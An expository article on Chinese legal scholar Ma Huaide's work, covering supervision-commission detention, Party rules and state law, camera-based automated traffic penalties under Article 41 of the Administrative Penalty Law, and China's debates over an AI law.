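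Ma is right that detention under a statute, with a time limit, is better than detention under a Party rule without one. Officials couldn't sue over internal discipline before the reform either, so it took away less than it might seem. But prosecutors see only the cases sent to them, and only after the detention. In 2016, according to figures quoted by Chen Yuefeng, the Party's discipline and supervision bodies punished 415,000 people and sent 11,000 to the justice system, fewer than 3 in 100. The figures don't show how many had been detained.

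Party supervision is also a weak check here, since each commission shares its offices and staff with the Party's own discipline body. Ma proposed letting employers decide on discipline for people like the hospital manager, partly to protect their right to a remedy, but the legislature gave that power to the commissions.

The law still does not provide for lawyers during the commission's investigation, a gap that 岡本梢 criticises in *中華人民共和国監察法と刑事訴訟法の関係*. An amendment in December 2024 made respect for human rights a basic principle, which Wei Changdong (2025), in *监察法制体系发展中"双向衔接"模式之提倡与重点选择*, considers its most important advance. But the amendment also allowed detention for up to eight months when the suspect could face ten years or more in prison.

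The legislature is also extending its review to the rules that commissions write. In *关于2025年备案审查工作情况的报告* (2025), the Legislative Affairs Commission (全国人大常委会法制工作委员会) reports pressing for all such documents to come under review. Such a review could remove an unlawful rule, but it wouldn't give a detained person a hearing.

Ma has a professional stake in the system. He is a vice-president of the national association for discipline inspection and supervision, and he edited one of the first textbooks on supervision law.

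### Party rules and state law

The shared offices raise a wider question about intra-Party regulations, the rules that the Party makes for its own bodies and members. If an official who belongs to the Party holds a lavish banquet at public expense, the Party can expel him under its own rules, but officials need a state law to fine or detain him. In his 2017 article, Ma wanted to keep this distinction clear and complained that using Party measures on non-members led the public to confuse Party discipline with law.

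By 2025 Ma emphasized joining the systems of state law and Party rules. In *坚持依法治国与制度治党、依规治党统筹推进、一体建设* (2025), he takes up Xi Jinping's December 2016 instruction to govern the country by law and the Party by rules as a single project. He praises the Party for bringing its own management under fixed rules and procedures, and calls Xi's statements on the subject an advance in Marxist theory.

The article follows official policy rather than leading it. According to Li Yao's *坚持依规治党和依法治国有机统一* (2026), the 2025 edition of the study outline on Xi's legal thought lists the unity of the two systems as one of its core principles. A Party legal official has since promised better mechanisms for coordinating Party regulations with state laws, according to 环球网.

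Joining Party rules and state law could help if it removes contradictions, such as a Party rule that allows what a statute forbids. But it can also make it harder to know whom to sue. Yang Jiejun (2020), in *New Changes and Developments of the Administrative System in Mainland China*, describes how reforms since 2018 have merged Party and government offices, and argues that administrative law has to rethink which bodies count as administrative. A citizen can sue a government bureau, but when a Party office takes over the bureau's work, the citizen first has to persuade a court that there is still an administrative body to sue.

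## How did digital government and AI enter Ma's work?

When a camera records an offence and a phone app collects the fine, it can be hard to tell which official, if any, made the decision.

Ma came to digital government and AI gradually, mostly through other people's research. He and his co-authors surveyed the literature on the subject in 2020 and 2022, and as a university president he has since given speeches about AI in education and scholarship. His own proposals are few and general. Some of his colleagues at CUPL went much further, and their work is easily mistaken for his.

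### Platforms and instant approvals

Ma and Li Huai published their review of the previous year's research in May 2020. The national association that Ma led had already included "Administrative law in the digital age" among the four topics of its 2019 annual meeting, at Anhui University.

Much of this research concerned internet companies. Liu Quan studied the duty of platforms to hand data to the government, as when a city asks a ride-hailing company for its trip records. Liu argued that officials can't justify such a demand just by invoking the public interest, and that they should request only what their purpose requires and follow a fair procedure. Cai Peiru studied the "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask a company to remove old information about them. Cai considered this right radical because it gives companies a job like a judge's, in which they must weigh one person's request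 against other people's rights.

Other scholars studied the government's own use of software. Some offices had begun to approve applications within seconds, with no human involved. Hu Minjie wanted the law to regulate who may run such a system, what rights applicants have and what procedure the system follows. Ma Yanxin (not known to be related to Ma Huaide) graded automated systems by how much they do without people, and predicted that the next big change would be software that can exercise discretion, as an official does when choosing the size of a fine.

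Ma and Li Huai give their own view of big data and AI in one paragraph near the end of a seventeen-page article. They write that these technologies bring new perspectives to the field and new challenges to law enforcement, and that government practice has adapted faster than theory. They want more work on how to regulate the technology and on due process and basic rights under it, but they don't say what due process should require of a computer. They also expect "data law" to become a promising field.

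### A fine from a roadside camera

Suppose a driver crosses a solid white line to let an ambulance through. A roadside camera photographs the car, but the ambulance is outside the frame. A few days later the driver finds a 200 yuan fine (about $30) in a traffic app. The photograph proves that the car crossed the line but doesn't show why, and no officer was there to see.

Yu Lingyun's *交警非现场执法的规范构建* describes how such a fine is issued. Sensors trigger a camera, which photographs the car, and the system stores the record automatically. Police use this method for speeding, illegal parking, driving without a seat belt and many other offences, and can share the evidence with other departments. For warnings and fines of up to 200 yuan, police may use a simplified procedure in which the driver views the offence and pays through an app or a self-service website. Yu notes that this can be called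 an automated penalty, because the driver deals with a machine throughout.

The Road Traffic Safety Law of 2003 first gave the police a basis for fining people from camera records. Article 41 of the NPC Standing Committee's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Administrative Penalty* (2021) set a general rule for all government bodies. The law, which took effect on 15 July 2021, revised the 1996 statute that Ma had helped to draft. Yu explains that Article 41 took over the core of the traffic rules and developed it.

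Article 41 applies where a statute or a State Council regulation provides for electronic monitoring. The equipment must pass legal and technical reviews, meet technical standards, and stand in a reasonable place with a clear sign. The authorities must publish its location. Records must be true, clear, complete and accurate. Officials must check this and can't use a record as evidence unless it passes. They must then tell the person promptly, make it easy to look up the record and reply, and not restrict the person's right to state their case, either openly or indirectly.

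This gives the driver a reasonable argument. The photograph is clear and accurate, but arguably incomplete because it doesn't show the ambulance. If the app offers a "pay" button and no practical way to explain, the police have probably also broken the rule on replies. A lot depends on how carefully someone checks the photographs, and an officer who approves hundreds a day is unlikely to wonder what was just outside the frame.

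The rule applies well beyond the traffic police. In 2021 the Ministry of Transport drafted changes to its enforcement procedures, and its explanatory note lists the legal and technical review among the additions. The draft also let officials deliver penalty decisions electronically, which the old procedures had ruled out, but only to people who had signed a consent form.

Shanghai's city inspectors began trying out remote enforcement in October 2020, and the city later rewrote its rules to fit Article 41. The city's note on the new rules gives shops that trade outside their premises as a typical target. Inspectors may use cameras for offences that are common, plainly visible and easy to judge. The shopkeeper with the out-of-date biscuits could therefore be fined on camera evidence for putting a rack of umbrellas on the pavement, but probably not for selling the biscuits.

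Li Qing (2023), in *论自动化行政的正当性基础*, points out that Article 41 covers automated collection of evidence but not automated penalties, which is a large gap. Li would let a government body introduce a system on its own authority, after an internal check, if the system stays within what the law already allows. But software that replaces officials in imposing a burden, such as a fine, would need new authority from the kind of law that gave the officials their power. Software that replaces them in granting a benefit would need only the applicant's consent. On this view, an app that issues the driver's fine by itself needs legal authority beyond Article 41.

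Ma wrote about the revision of the Penalty Law while the legislature was preparing it. In a 2020 article, which Ma and Li Ce cite in their 2022 review, he proposed that the law define a penalty as a sanction for breaching administrative order and sort penalties into five kinds, according to whether they affect liberty, reputation, property, conduct or qualifications. The review's section on penalties lists questions for future research, such as whether an offender must be at fault and when a penalty is void. Neither his proposals nor these questions concern cameras. The closest the review comes to automation is a summary of Li Qing's suggestion that software could help to keep fines equal in similar cases. Ma may well have a view on Article 41, but he doesn't give it in the review.

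### Digital government as a tool

A month after the revised law took effect, the Party and the State Council issued their plan for law-based government for 2021 to 2025. According to Dong Xiaowen and Hu Wen's *以法治化赋能数字政府建设* (2022), it was the first official document to use the term "digital law-based government" (数字法治政府). The term refers to the use of data and software in administration, under the same legal limits as any other official act. The plan called for using the internet, big data and AI to help officials act according to law, as Wang Bin recounts in *自动化行政中算法的法律控制* (2023).

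Ma followed official policy here too, and took up the term quickly. He and Li Ce used it as a heading in their review of the research of 2021. Two years earlier, Ma and Li Huai had split similar work between "automated administration" and "internet administrative law". The official language also appears in CUPL's notice for Ma's 2025 book, which lists "smart and efficient" (智能高效) among seven qualities that law-based government should have.

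Ma and Li Ce call the subject valuable and popular, but find some of the research hollow and inflated. Some scholars had started to speak of "digital administrative law", as if computers had fundamentally changed the field. Ma and Li disagree, writing that digitalisation is mainly useful to administrative law as a tool. They warn against giving the tool priority over the law.

Ma and Li therefore advise scholars to study real cases instead of relying on imagined futures, and to connect their work to established theory. They also want scholars, especially younger ones, to care less about how much they publish. They suggest that law journals print somewhat fewer articles on digital government and more on basic theory and on an administrative code, Ma's main cause at the time. They accuse journals of chasing citation scores, which suggests that they thought fashionable topics were displacing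 more important work.

Article 41 partly supports them. Officials always had to base a penalty on sound evidence and hear the person's side, and the article mostly spells out what those duties mean when the evidence is a photograph. A lawyer who knew ordinary administrative law well could have written much of it without knowing how image recognition works.

The argument is weaker once software makes the decision. Zha Yunfei, whose work Ma and Li summarise, distinguishes software that assists an official from software that exercises discretion alone, and argues that existing theory can justify only the first. Wang Bin adds that someone, often a private software designer, has to translate the law into code. To enforce the ban on crossing a solid line, for example, a designer must decide whether one wheel on the line counts, and for how long it must be there. The legislature never voted on those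 choices, but they determine who gets a fine. Software that fills in the content of the law in this way is doing part of an official's job, and if it learns its rules from data, even the designer may be unable to say what they are.

Other scholars have proposed more detailed remedies. Zhang Qingbo (2025), in *数字赋能政府监管的法治风险及其因应*, wants automated systems to tell people their procedural rights and to pause at a set point to hear what they have to say. Zhang would also limit which decisions an algorithm may take, let people refuse a purely automated decision, and require human checks on accuracy. For the driver, the app would hold the fine until someone had read the explanation about the ambulance. These measures would fit Ma's call for due process, but Ma didn't propose them.

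He and Li Ce also cover personal information, on which China passed a general protection law in 2021. They cite Jiang Hongzhen, who notes that this law binds government bodies as well as companies, so the police who store the driver's photograph have duties towards the driver too. In brief remarks of their own, Ma and Li say they want government data opened to the public only if the risks to personal data stay under control. They also ask how the new law's administrative rules fit with the constitution and civil law, and leave the question to future research.

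### The World Jurists Forums

Ma made his next statements as head of a law school. In May 2022, CUPL held the first World Jists Forum, which it planned to hold every two years. The theme was how legal education was changing in the digital era, and 28 speakers from 18 countries and regions took part. CUPL's short account of the forum doesn't include what Ma said.

The second forum, on 16 May 2024, dealt with legal education and research in the age of AI. It brought 120 experts to CUPL's Haidian campus on the university's 72nd anniversary, and Ma gave the welcome speech. According to CUPL's *Legal Education and Research in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he called 2024 a pivotal year for AI and described how the technology was changing production, commerce, education and government. He thought legal professionals had a critical role in dealing with these changes. He said CUPL's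 response included updating courses, changing teaching methods and adjusting academic standards.

Ma told the forum that AI was "bringing unprecedented challenges and opportunities for China and other countries" in legal education and research, according to China Daily's report, *Legal experts call for more research on AI law* (Cao, 2024). He said that legal workers should take responsibility for research on these changes. In the article, he doesn't call for a statute on AI or name a rule that one should contain, though the headline could suggest otherwise.

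Some guests were more specific. James Speta of Northwestern University wanted new rules on civil liability, which determine who pays when AI causes harm. James Bacchus, a former chairman of the World Trade Organization's appeals body, warned of enormous risks if a few people monopolised AI. Ma was giving a welcome speech as host, and hosts rarely take sides in those. But the speech is also his fullest statement on AI from his years at CUPL, and it is more about teaching lawyers than controlling the technology.

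### Ma's 2026 speech on AI and the humanities

Ma returned to AI as president of Renmin University, at the People's Daily Online forum of university presidents on 27 November 2026. The forum's theme was developing education, science and talent together. *人民网2026大学校长论坛在京举办* (孙 and 李, 2026) reports that education ministry officials attended, along with leaders and scholars from nearly a hundred universities.

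孙's headline for the report on Ma's speech calls for AI and the humanities and social sciences to "empower" each other (双向赋能). Presumably this means that AI gives historians, lawyers and economists new ways to work, while their fields help decide how people should build and use it. If these fields do help shape AI, Renmin, with its focus on the social sciences, has something to offer that an engineering school may not, rather than mainly having to adapt.

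Other university heads also talked about AI that autumn. Nearly every president brought it up in speeches at the start of term in September, as 科技日报's *高校校长为何集体忧虑AI* (2026) describes. Gao Song of Peking University, for instance, warned that students who rely on a machine's answers and stop asking whether they are true will become lazy thinkers and lose their creativity. The headline of Ma's speech sounds more hopeful. It is a position on what universities should do with AI, and we can't tell from it whether he wants a new law on AI.

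### Who worked on an AI law?

In March 2024, two months before the second World Jurists Forum, a group of legal academics published an unofficial draft AI law, called the scholars' draft here. The group included Zhang Linghan of CUPL. Ma was the university's president but did not write the draft.

Another group of experts wrote a model law that competed with the scholars' draft. Later that year, Zhang contributed to Yang Jianjun and colleagues' *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* (2024), a symposium on both texts. The journal's editors wrote in their introduction that most scholars now wanted faster AI legislation but still disagreed about its aims, structure and rules. The symposium opens with the argument that an AI law should give equal weight to safety and development because the two depend on each other.

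Ma knew at least some of Zhang's work, since he and Li Ce had summarised Zhang's article on holding internet platforms responsible for their algorithms in their 2022 review. Zhang wanted platforms to assess their algorithms and file details with the authorities in advance. If an algorithm later did harm, officials could demand an explanation and compare it with what the platform had filed. This would make it harder for a company to claim that nobody could have known. Ma and Li did not say whether they agreed.

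CUPL vice president Shi Jianzhong called for AI legislation in December 2025. Shi had worked under Ma and chaired the main session of the 2024 forum, but Ma had left for Renmin by December 2025, so the call isn't evidence of Ma's opinion. Ma Yide, who also speaks on AI law, is a different person.

Renmin's own law journal published a more cautious view in November 2025, shortly before news of Ma's appointment came out. In *人工智能立法的基本问题*, Mei Xiaying of the University of International Business and Economics argues that conditions are not yet fully right for a single AI law (Mei, 2025). Mei writes that law can respond to technology only slowly and within limits, and that a unified statute would need new ideas of its own to hold it together. Mei suggests basing it on deep-learning algorithms and the relationship between people and machines.

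The government has since moved closer to an AI law. By June 2026, China had committed to further research on AI legislation and then to a draft, according to *中國人工智能立法：從防風險到求適配* (2026), an article in a Hong Kong journal. Its author worries that lawmakers will work from a list of fears and treat all AI alike. The article recommends asking instead whether a system's judgement matches its abilities and the task it is given. For example, a traffic camera is very good at detecting that a car has crossed a line but does not understand the purpose of an ambulance. National laws usually go through three readings in the standing committee, so a law still awaiting an official draft in June was unlikely to pass by the end of 2026.
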